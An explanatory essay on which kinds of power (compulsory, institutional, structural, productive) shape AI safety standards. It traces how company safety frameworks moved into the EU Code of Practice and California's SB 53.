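# Which kinds of power shape who defines AI safety standards

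## What is an AI safety standard, and who writes them?

An AI safety standard is a document that specifies what a developer must test, show or do for its AI system to count as acceptably safe. A few are laws, but most are voluntary: a company publishes a policy about its own models, an engineering committee agrees on a procedure, or a group of firms signs a pledge at a summit. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and argues that lawmakers, unable to keep pace with the technology, have left much of the detail to technical bodies and industry groups. Those groups, which voters did not choose, then decide what "safe" means in practice. Schiff describes the technical bodies as fairly opaque and sometimes captured, meaning they end up serving the interests they deal with.

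Much of the argument concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, but definitions differ. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no cut-off for a model's size. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, counts only highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. Under the second definition, someone has to judge whether a model could be that dangerous before the rules apply to it.

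Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, or the number of calculations used to train one. Rule-writers like the second sense because a developer can count calculations before anybody knows what the finished model can do. To find that out, testers run a capability evaluation, in which they give the model a set of tasks and score the results. In safety work, these are often tasks that someone could misuse a model to do, such as breaking into a computer network. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a large expert review, notes that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world.

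### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Under World Trade Organization rules, compliance with a standard is voluntary. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation". ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) says people often confuse the two.

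In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) start from a looser definition of a standard, an agreed-upon way of doing something, and then ask who has to agree. Sony wrote a specification for its Betamax video cassettes. If Betamax had outsold VHS, Sony's specification would have been the standard, with no committee involved.

The looser sense of "standard" suits AI better than the ISO/IEC definition. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* reports, based on interviews with 50 standards experts, that guidance from industry groups and government institutes often works like a formal standard in practice. The paper still keeps to the ISO/IEC definition because the wider one takes in too many documents to study at once.

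They also explain why firms need to be pushed to adopt safety standards but not other standards. A railway company adopts the common track gauge without persuasion because its trains can't run otherwise. A safety standard deals with harm that falls on other people, so a firm that ignores it may lose nothing.

Law is the most direct source of a standard's influence. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written to support the Act) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't use it must prove compliance another way, so most firms will probably use it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that judges have already held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". Trade rules have a weaker effect, encouraging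 countries to base technical regulations on international standards but allowing broad exceptions.

Governments can also set terms as buyers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause for AI. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that contractors would have to supply, on request, documentation consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework is voluntary, but the clause would make part of it compulsory for companies that want the contract. The contractors' trade association, CGP, warned in *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) that overbroad use of the clause would impose "significant and unwarranted burdens".

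Of the routes to setting safety standards, insurance has the best historical precedent. In 1894 property insurers, alarmed by fires from electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories to write standards and certify products against them. No law made manufacturers comply, but insurers and retailers came to treat the laboratory's mark as a test of whether a product was acceptable. Electrical codes then adopted the standards. For example, the laboratory's standard for a device that cuts off dangerous electrical arcs appeared in 1996, and the US code required the device in 1999. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to do the same for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. (Three of them, including the lead author, work for a company that issues one of the competing AI standards.) So far insurers have little power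 over AI standards. They have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies, and the specialist cover on sale stops at about $50 million.

Courts are harder to predict. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. Many tugs had no radio, so the owners could point to common practice, but Judge Learned Hand still found them negligent because a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported technology cases and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, while non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to lose a case. An article on Lawfare, a legal site, gives non-compliance more weight, saying that courts generally treat failure to meet safety-oriented industry standards as "strongly probative of negligence". Both views can be right, since a party can win despite strong evidence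 against it. But Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially wary of AI standards, because committees are writing them before much experience of accidents has built up, whereas with railways and cars the accidents came before the standards.

### Five choices in one rule

Whatever its form, a safety standard has to settle which danger matters, how to measure it, how much is too much, who judges the result and what happens next. Leaving any of these open gives the choice to whoever applies the standard.

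A hypothetical AI safety standard requires a developer to run its own test before releasing a new model. The developer must recruit 200 adults with no training in biology and give them a written planning exercise about making a dangerous pathogen. Half of them may use the model, and the other half only a search engine. If the model raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points, the developer must add safeguards before release.

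The pathogen rule addresses the danger that a model will help untrained people. One reason to choose this danger is a 2026 expert consensus statement, cited in a World Internet Conference report, which warns that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. But the same report lists fraud and cyberattacks among the harms that are already common, and notes that biological misuse has not shown up in frequent incidents. Someone who went by the incident record would test for fraud first, which would protect people who lose their savings to scams better than the pathogen rule does. If the rule kept the pathogen but replaced "untrained people" with "trained biologists", it would also cover the makers of specialist biology software that no amateur could operate.

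A multiple-choice quiz would cost far less than a trial with 200 volunteers, but it would test the model's answers rather than what a person can do with the model's help. The rule would cost even less to meet if it required only that the developer have a written testing procedure. Schiff calls this a process-based standard, whereas an outcome-based standard sets a performance target. Trout and colleagues compare a process-based standard to asking whether a car has brakes instead of how quickly it stops. A large company can meet any version of the rule. A university lab might manage the written procedure and the quiz but not the trial, so the version that protects the public best may also keep small developers out.

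The type of threshold can determine whether a model passes. Suppose 12 of the 100 people with a search engine succeed, and 20 of the 100 with the model. The gain of eight points is under the limit, so the developer releases the model. If the limit were instead a 50% increase in the number of people who succeed, the same model would fail, since 20 is two-thirds more than 12. The comparison group matters just as much. If the first 100 people used last year's best model instead of a search engine, and 19 of them succeeded, the new model would pass under either limit because it adds only one point. Developers could then raise the danger a little with each new model without ever failing the test.

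The trial's result still has to be interpreted. With groups this small, chance has such a large effect that the 95% margin of error around the eight-point gain runs from about minus 2 to plus 18. The developer can truthfully report that the trial found no statistically reliable effect, while a health ministry can truthfully reply that the real effect may be well over the limit. The rule as written leaves the decision to the developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this complaint about voluntary commitments in general, arguing that companies define what safety means, check themselves against their own definition and interpret what they find. An external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety work, would change who holds that discretion but not the margin of error.

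What a standard requires after a bad result determines who bears the burden. If the company only has to include the result in a public report, customers and rivals learn about it and the model is still released. If the model must refuse questions about infectious disease, the public is safer, but nursing students and vaccine researchers lose a useful tool. A ban on release would be stricter, but the rule applies only "before release", so a company could keep a failing model for its own staff without breaking it.

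### The documents that now do this work

Cihon (2019) made the early case for international AI standards in *Standards for AI Governance*. Cihon argued that existing international bodies could help experts agree on standards, which treaties, government purchasing and market pressure would then spread worldwide. Leading AI labs were "conspicuously absent" from the committees at the time. Cihon also warned that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort, because such research is too far removed from the market.

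Those bodies have since published AI standards. Developers and governments, meanwhile, have produced a good many documents of their own, and five kinds now act as safety standards:

- Company safety frameworks come from the developers themselves, and set out which dangerous capabilities a firm tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples.
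- Formal standards come from standards bodies, such as ISO and IEC with their joint standard 42001 on managing AI, and the European bodies that write harmonised standards.
- Statutes and codes come from legislatures and regulators, as with the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice that goes with it, South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53.
- Government benchmarks and guidance come from public agencies such as NIST, which issued the risk framework in the purchasing clause, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which has published research on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems.
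- Signed pledges come from companies, usually with a government as host, as at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The first kind has grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Few governments require these practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds few substantive standards in existing regulation: companies generally must have some kind of safety and security policy, but in some places it may not need to be detailed.

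The formal documents are not much more specific about results. Trout and colleagues compared how four of them handle one ordinary fault, models making things up. AIUC-1, their own company's standard, prescribes particular safeguards and requires passing outside tests for certification. NIST's framework names the problem and recommends ways to reduce it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention it. More generally, ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability testing and NIST's framework recommends it, but neither sets a minimum score. AIUC-1 does set scores, but it covers businesses that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. For a danger like the pathogen in the invented rule, the developer's own framework therefore mostly determines what is acceptable.

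## What are the four kinds of power, and how can we tell which is at work?

Suppose a company sets its own limit for dangerous biology results and everyone else adopts it. The company clearly has power, but it isn't obvious which kind. It may have threatened to leave the country if lawmakers chose a stricter limit. Its draft may have been the only one a committee had to consider. Or officials may assume that the people who build AI models are the ones who understand them. The difference matters because a law against such threats wouldn't give the committee a second draft.

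In *Power in International Politics*, the political scientists Barnett and Duvall (2005) sorted cases like these into four kinds of power. They wrote soon after the US invasion of Iraq, when much of their field took power to mean one state using weapons or money to make another do what it wants. They thought this was only one kind. They defined power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape how far actors (people, firms, states or other organisations) can control their own circumstances.

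Power in this sense needn't be intentional. Civilians hit by a stray bomb experience the power of whoever dropped it. A company that writes a safety framework for its own engineers may likewise narrow what regulators later consider, without meaning to. Free persuasion doesn't count as power, because otherwise every well-supported expert opinion would look like domination. If a biologist shows officials good evidence that a model helps amateurs make pathogens, and they change their minds, the biologist has influenced the standard without exercising power over anyone. But Barnett and Duvall think that completely voluntary persuasion is rare.

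### Two distinctions, four kinds

The four kinds come from crossing two distinctions. The first is between interaction and constitution. In an interaction, the actors already exist, with their own interests and abilities, and one acts on another, for example by pointing a gun and giving an order. In constitution, the relation makes the actors what they are. For example, nobody can be a master without a slave. The second distinction is between direct relations, which connect particular actors or positions, and diffuse ones, which work at a distance through rules, habits or shared ideas.

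| | Direct relation | Diffuse relation |
|---|---|---|
| Power works through what actors do to each other | Compulsory | Institutional |
| Power works by making actors what they are | Structural | Productive |

Compulsory power is one actor's direct control over what another does. Armies and money are the familiar means, but Barnett and Duvall also include campaigners shaming a company into changing its labour practices and the World Bank imposing policies on a borrowing country. Although the Bank is an institution, this is compulsory power because it acts on the borrower directly.

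Institutional power is indirect control through rules, procedures and agendas that limit what others can choose. Barnett and Duvall say that human rights stayed off the United Nations agenda for decades after the Second World War, so nobody had to vote them down. Rules also outlast the people who wrote them, and can go on favouring one group in ways nobody planned. But if one actor controls an institution completely, Barnett and Duvall treat the institution as that actor's tool, and the power as compulsory. An example would be a standards committee that one AI company completely but unofficially controlled.

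Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as employer and worker. The relation gives the two sides unequal abilities and different interests. It can also lead people in the weaker position to see the arrangement as natural, and so help maintain it without being forced.

Productive power works through shared knowledge and language, which determine what counts as a problem and who counts as an expert. When governments call a state "rogue", they can justify actions against it that they couldn't justify against other states. In the laws of war, the categories "civilian" and "combatant" protect some people and put others at greater risk. No single actor controls these categories, and they shape powerful actors as well as weak ones.

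Several kinds of power can work together. Barnett and Duvall's example is the Global Compact, a small UN office that invited corporations to sign up to nine principles of good conduct. The UN set rules that could constrain the signatories (institutional power). The scheme gave outsiders standing to comment on a company's record, which let them shame it into changing (compulsory power). Its designers also hoped to create a new kind of company, the "socially responsible corporation", that would follow the principles because of how it saw itself (productive power). An AI safety pledge could work in all three ways, even with no penalty for breaking it.

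### The argument behind the typology

The typology grew out of decades of argument over a simpler idea. In 1957 Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B as far as A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they'd keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power. Dahl expressed this as a subtraction:

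M = p₁ − p₂

The amount of A's power over B, M, is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A doesn't. If a professor's threat to fail a student raises the chance that the student reads a certain book over the holidays from 1% to 99%, M is 0.98. If a government orders AI developers to run a test they already run, M is about 0 because the order hardly changes the chance that they run it.

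Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, recounts the debate over Dahl's study of who got proposals adopted in the city of New Haven. Dahl found that different people led in different policy areas. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that he had missed the people who keep proposals from coming up at all. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that power can also shape what people want, so that they never develop a grievance. Barnett and Duvall draw on Bachrach and Baratz for institutional power, on Lukes for structural power, and on the French philosopher Michel Foucault for productive power. Foucault saw human beings as products of power as well as its targets.

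Baldwin thinks the usual version of this story is unfair to Dahl, who had written about agenda control as early as 1953 and once worked out that there could be some 14,000 types of influence. In 1974 Lukes defined power as always harming the people subject to it, but in 2005 he accepted that it can benefit them, with examples such as seat belts and teaching. A company that imposes a safety standard on everyone else may likewise protect them by doing so.

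### Fitting the kinds to AI

The four kinds of power map onto AI in an obvious way. State coercion, such as a fine or a ban, is compulsory power. Company agenda-setting is institutional power, as when a committee works from a firm's draft. Control of compute is structural power, because a lab that owns data centres is in a different position from one that rents from it. Expert framing is productive power. The term "frontier model", for instance, draws attention to the most capable systems and away from ordinary software that wrongly refuses someone a loan.

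This works as a first sort, but the categories overlap. Companies can coerce, by cutting off an evaluator after an unwelcome report or by threatening to keep a product out of a country. States can set agendas, by hosting a summit and choosing whom to invite. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) uses a different scheme (instrumental, structural and discursive power) and applies all three kinds to both governments and corporations. Expertise is also hard to place in a single category. *Power in global governance*, a typology from global health research, matches expertise to Barnett and Duvall's productive power, but moral and discursive power to both the productive and the compulsory kind. For example, an expert panel might define a danger and later publicly shame a company for ignoring it.

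Compute is the hardest to place, because control of it can involve any of the four kinds:

- A government that withholds chips from a foreign company exercises compulsory power, since it directly restricts what that company can do.
- If a public data centre rations computing time by rules that favour large applicants, those applicants benefit from institutional power.
- The relation between a cloud provider and an AI start-up that depends on it is structural. The start-up's position determines what it can train, and gives it an interest in staying on good terms with its landlord.
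- When a law uses the number of training calculations as a sign of danger, and people come to think of "large" and "dangerous" as much the same thing, productive power is at work.

So knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell you which kind of power they have used. You also need to know what they did with the chips, or what others came to believe about them.

### Two meanings of "structural power"

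Much writing about AI uses "structural power" in another sense, which comes from Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. She defined it as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She gave it four sources: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. *Strangely inspired* argues for reviving her framework because it treats these sources as interacting and so gives a picture of the whole system. Herrera (2026) applies the framework to AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* and finds structural power in control over finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and standards, among other things.

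A government that can cut off the world's supply of advanced chips has structural power as Strange defines it, but its power over a company that loses its chips is compulsory in Barnett and Duvall's sense. They place Strange's argument about American dominance under institutional power, although they think that dominance involves all four kinds.

Strange's version is good for seeing who is ahead across a whole economy, but less useful for asking who defines safety standards. If control over standards is already a form of structural power, as it is for Herrera, then it is true by definition that structural power decides who controls the standards. From here on, "structural power" has Barnett and Duvall's meaning, and "Strange's structural power" refers to her wider sense.

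### Can "power" explain too much?

Some scholars think the concept of power was already too broad before Barnett and Duvall wrote about it. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, accepts that actors can have power without intending its effects. In 1992, for example, Germany's central bank kept interest rates high to fight inflation at home, which helped trigger a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira. Guzzini counts this as power, but he objects to using the same word for effects that come from no particular actor.

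If every advantage is power, Guzzini argues, then a free-rider is powerful, even though free-riders are at the mercy of the system they profit from. If every constraint is power, the word means little more than "society". He would therefore keep "power" for what actors can bring about. He calls the rest "governance", by which he means shared practices and ideas that favour some people over others. (In AI policy, "governance" usually just means rules and oversight.)

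Guzzini also worries that people use power as a substitute for an explanation. One example in *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) is the claim by some scholars that the United States had enough power to win the Vietnam War but lacked the will to use it. Guzzini writes that the trouble with such an argument is "not that it is wrong, but that it cannot go wrong", because it can fit any result.

Barnett and Duvall reply that the split between power and governance is a false dichotomy, because governing always involves power. They add that their four kinds of power are compatible, that each can shape the others, and that none is the most basic. They also say that Guzzini limits power to intended effects, which seems to be a misreading, at least of the 1993 article.

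Much of this dispute is about labels, since Guzzini wants scholars to study both halves anyway. But the reply doesn't remove the danger of circular explanation. Saying that AI companies got a weak standard because they are powerful explains nothing if the weak standard is the only evidence of their power. The claim needs other evidence, preferably from before the standard existed.

### A test of which kind dominates

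Dahl's subtraction suggests a way to compare the four kinds of power. For a given safety standard, we can ask replacing which power-holder, with all else fixed, would most change the standard's five choices: the danger, the measure, the threshold, the judge and the consequence.

The invented pathogen rule, under which the developer runs its own trial with untrained adults, can show how this works. One could make four separate changes:

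- Replace a government that only asks for cooperation with one that issues fines. The developer might then have to hire an external evaluator and delay a release, so the judge and the consequence change. It would probably go on testing for pathogens.
- Let consumer groups, instead of the developer's staff, write the first draft. The threshold might become stricter, and fraud might join pathogens on the list of dangers.
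- Give a public laboratory ownership of the data centres, so that the developer becomes its tenant. The laboratory could run the trial itself and refuse to host a model that failed.
- Let officials turn to fraud investigators instead of biosecurity specialists as the recognised experts. The danger changes, and the measure and threshold have to change with it, since a trial about pathogens reveals nothing about scams.

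Changing the experts alters this imaginary rule the most, because the other choices depend so heavily on the danger. These are guesses, and the answer could be different for another rule.

Dahl's measure also shows why it's better to look at the five choices separately. Suppose the threat of a fine raises the chance that the developer hires an external evaluator from 20% to 90%, but raises the chance that it tests for pathogens only from 95% to 96%. The government's power is 0.7 over the choice of judge and 0.01 over the choice of danger. These figures shouldn't be added together, because Dahl saw no valid way to combine differences in the responses an actor can get, the number of people who respond and the change in probability into one measure. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the police could stop about half the students near his office from parking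 too long, and he thought it arbitrary to say who had more power. So the test produces a list of changes, and someone still has to judge which matter most.

Real changes of power-holder provide better evidence than imagined ones. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes one involving the AI Diffusion Rule, a US rule on chip exports. A new administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. The change of government altered one policy a great deal and the other much less. (Neither was a safety standard, and in real life other things never stay completely fixed.)

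One problem with the test is that its result depends on who the replacement is. Swapping one AI company for another with the same interests may change nothing, even if companies as a group decide everything. Another problem is that nobody holds productive power the way a minister holds office. The nearest thing to a change of holder is a change in whose knowledge counts, and that could take decades.

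Imagining an actor replaced to see whether a standard would change is most likely to mislead when either of two actors could keep the standard in place. If a company and its regulator both want the biology test, replacing only one of them would not remove it, so both would look powerless. Imagining them replaced together as well as separately corrects this.

The test is only meant to identify which kind of power dominates for one standard at one time, and that kind needn't be more basic than the others. Barnett and Duvall might object to the test because they reject any "gladiatorial competition" between the kinds, but this claim is narrower than the ones they reject.

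### What to look for

Before anyone can imagine changing the holder of a power, they have to find out which kinds are present. Each leaves different evidence:

- Compulsory power usually involves a demand, a threat or reward behind it, and a change of behaviour afterwards. The best evidence is a company doing something that it had publicly opposed. The order of events can mislead, though. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president gets instant obedience for every new policy, until it turns out that the head of sales had suggested each one. Likewise, if a government announces a rule that a company proposed to it in private, the official record alone will give the government too much credit.
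- For institutional power, look at who had a seat, who wrote the first draft, and which proposals disappeared before a vote. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, complains that they mixed up proposals that somebody covertly blocked with those that lost out to a general bias in the system. Early drafts and minutes can help to tell the two apart. If one company secretly forced the committee to drop an item, that is closer to compulsory power.
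- Structural power shows when position predicts behaviour better than personality does. Different organisations in the same position want similar standards, and a person who moves from one position to another changes their mind. Acceptance alone proves little. Lukes discussed steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air, and Baldwin replies that they may have been weighing it against their jobs. An external evaluator that accepts a company's restrictions may also have decided that limited access is better than none.
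- Productive power is easiest to see in what opponents agree on. If a company and its fiercest critics argue over the threshold for biological risk, and neither asks why biology comes first, something has already settled the danger for both of them. Guzzini, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, notes that such assumptions stop working once people have to defend them consciously. A loud public argument about what "safety" means is therefore a sign that this power is weakening.

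These signs are weak evidence of power if the actor merely benefits from the result. A chip maker, for example, might profit from a standard it had no part in writing.

### Four rival claims about AI

People who write about AI and power tend to give one of four accounts of what shapes the rules. According to the company-capture account, AI firms have taken over decisions that belong to the public. *A Roadmap for Action*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI investment is about "hoarding power for the few" by controlling information and infrastructure and supporting political allies. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) says that firms controlling the main AI models are acquiring quasi-governance roles that used to belong to public institutions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* partly agrees. It calls the shift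 of power from public to private hands the most important limit on what existing institutions can do about AI's risks, but notes that states can still regulate markets and control strategic inputs.

Supporters of state primacy put more weight on those remaining powers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) summarises the closest academic version of this position, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on how states turn corporate infrastructure and supply chains into weapons of national power. On this view, when the whole world depends on a technology that a company owns, a government can use that dependence for its own ends. The paper contrasts this with Strange's argument in *The Retreat of the State* that markets now dominate governments on many crucial issues.

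Others start from compute, arguing that nobody can build or properly study a frontier model without it. Hardly anyone seems to defend the strongest version, in which compute decides everything else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats control of compute as one of several tools for governing AI. Herrera comes closer, describing a chain in which infrastructure shapes what AI can do, but that chain begins with finance rather than compute.

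In the last account, ideas come first. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic gain authority by presenting a particular future, and their own place in it, as natural. Despite the paper's title, this is productive power in Barnett and Duvall's terms. The paper cites Ferretti's argument that AI governance relies too much on self-regulation, partly because companies have convinced others that only they know enough to govern responsibly.

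These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because company capture and state primacy are about who decides, while the claims about compute and ideas are about what enables them to decide. For example, AI companies might dominate because of their compute, or because of what people believe about their expertise. The AI Now Institute's *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* combines the accounts. It says that large firms increasingly define career incentives, prestige and what counts as leading-edge work in AI research, and that this drives demand for computing resources only they can supply.

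The sources mostly argue for their accounts without saying what would prove them wrong. Applied to safety standards, the accounts do lead to different expectations:

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company capture | Laws copy company policies and leave out dangers that would be expensive for companies to address; a new government changes little | Companies accept costly terms that they openly fought |
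| State primacy | The same company behaves differently in different countries, and standards change when governments do | Governments with strong legal powers still adopt the companies' own tests |
| Compute as the root | Whoever controls chips and data centres sets the standards, and a shift in control brings new standards | Actors with little compute write rules that its owners follow |
| Ideas as the root | Rivals with opposed interests choose the same dangers; standards change when a new group of experts gains standing | Companies or governments drop an accepted danger as soon as it becomes expensive |

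Some evidence fits more than one row. A law that copies a company's safety framework can result from company capture, but also from legislators, companies and campaigners having all learned about AI risk from the same experts. Telling these explanations apart requires checking what the company's opponents asked for. Shared ideas are the better explanation if the opponents wanted the same tests, but capture becomes more likely if they proposed different tests and the legislators ignored them.

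## How do AI companies' own safety policies become law?

If AI companies have captured the rules, we should find laws that copy company policies. The text of California's SB 53, the first state law aimed at frontier models, suggests that it does this. Its opening findings state that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). The law then requires large developers to create, use, and publish such frameworks.

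Copying company safety policies into law doesn't by itself prove regulatory capture. We also need to trace the text from 2023 onwards to see which parts survived, which were dropped and who pushed for each outcome.

### From pledge to policy and back

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to publicly report what the systems could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect "unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The commitments included no penalties or instructions for what a company should do if a test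 went badly.

Company safety frameworks filled that gap. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both make promises that take effect only if tests find a dangerous capability. Anthropic graded its models by "AI safety levels", an idea it took from laboratories that handle germs, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical and allowed release only if the score, after safeguards, was medium or lower. Without any regulator, the two companies had made all five of the choices that a safety standard involves, and they judged their own compliance.

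Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The idea came from the 2023 frameworks. The summit added more signatories and government hosts, but each company still set its own thresholds.

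Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, described this process while it was still under way, using social media as a precedent. Facebook and Instagram copied Twitter's verification marks, and the EU later made platforms' voluntary complaint procedures compulsory. Gupta saw signs of the same process in AI, where companies had popularised model cards, which are fact sheets about a model, and the EU's AI Act encourages some developers to use them.

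A company copies its rival's practice so as not to look less responsible, and a busy legislator is glad to find a text that large firms have already accepted. By then hardly anyone asks whether developers should write these documents in the first place, which is a form of institutional power even if no company planned it.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which began to be drafted in September 2024. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) count 13 leading scientists in charge and about 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society. The European Commission says participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. It also invited the model developers,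 as the Code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the drafters.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). In Barnett and Duvall's terms, these advantages were mostly institutional. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati say that the Commission gave a few US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text towards the end of the process. These critics are all campaigning for a stricter Code, but the Commission's account confirms the separate workshops.

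The drafts give better evidence of the companies' influence than access alone, which doesn't show that they changed anything. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional for developers to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, civil-society participants objected that external evaluators would then examine only the risks that the developer had picked. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act were also worried, and that the pressure came from the Trump administration as well as from US companies.

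The final Code of July 2025 has 40 measures, by the count of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that "model providers obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

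The Code calls for a "Safety and Security Framework" from developers of the most powerful models, which is the company safety framework under a slightly different name. The main change is that the developer must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so a public body can question it. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty in return, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods satisfy the Act.

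OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission weakened its own position by using signatures to measure success, because companies could then threaten not to sign unless they got changes. That would be compulsory power, but the threat was weaker than it looked because the AI Act binds companies that don't sign, and the Commission can make the Code the official test of compliance without their agreement.

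### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than a set amount of compute. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside evaluators. The framework must also cover how they secure "unreleased model weights", a phrase that also appears in the White House pledge. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.

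The law's requirement is fairly weak, because the framework only has to describe how the company approaches these topics. A company has to describe how it sets a threshold, but the law doesn't set the threshold itself. The company also has to describe its use of outside evaluators, and one that hardly uses any could presumably comply by saying so.

The legislature chose a short list of catastrophic risks and left developers to decide how to measure them, set the thresholds and do most of the judging. The developer also decides what to do about a dangerous model, but the state can punish a developer that breaks its own rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company in the top category, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

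I wouldn't call the law empty, because before 2026 a company that ignored its framework mainly risked bad publicity.

 Now it is breaking the law, and so is a company that makes a materially false statement about following its framework.

### What happens when a company rewrites its framework?

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework not to release a model that raises amateurs' success at planning a pathogen by more than ten percentage points, and its new model raises it by 12. If the company releases the model anyway, the attorney general can sue. But the company could first raise its limit to 15 points. SB 53 then requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The model could be on sale for weeks before the public saw the new limit, unless the risk summary published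 with the model revealed it.

The framework must still contain protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a dishonest justification might count as a false statement.

Companies do rewrite these documents, and in both directions:

- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.
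- In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its framework.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone while others carried on wouldn't make the world safer. It promised regular public risk reports instead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their own restraint depend on what their competitors do. It is reasonable for a company to worry about competitors, but that worry is also an argument for a common minimum standard, which SB 53 doesn't set.

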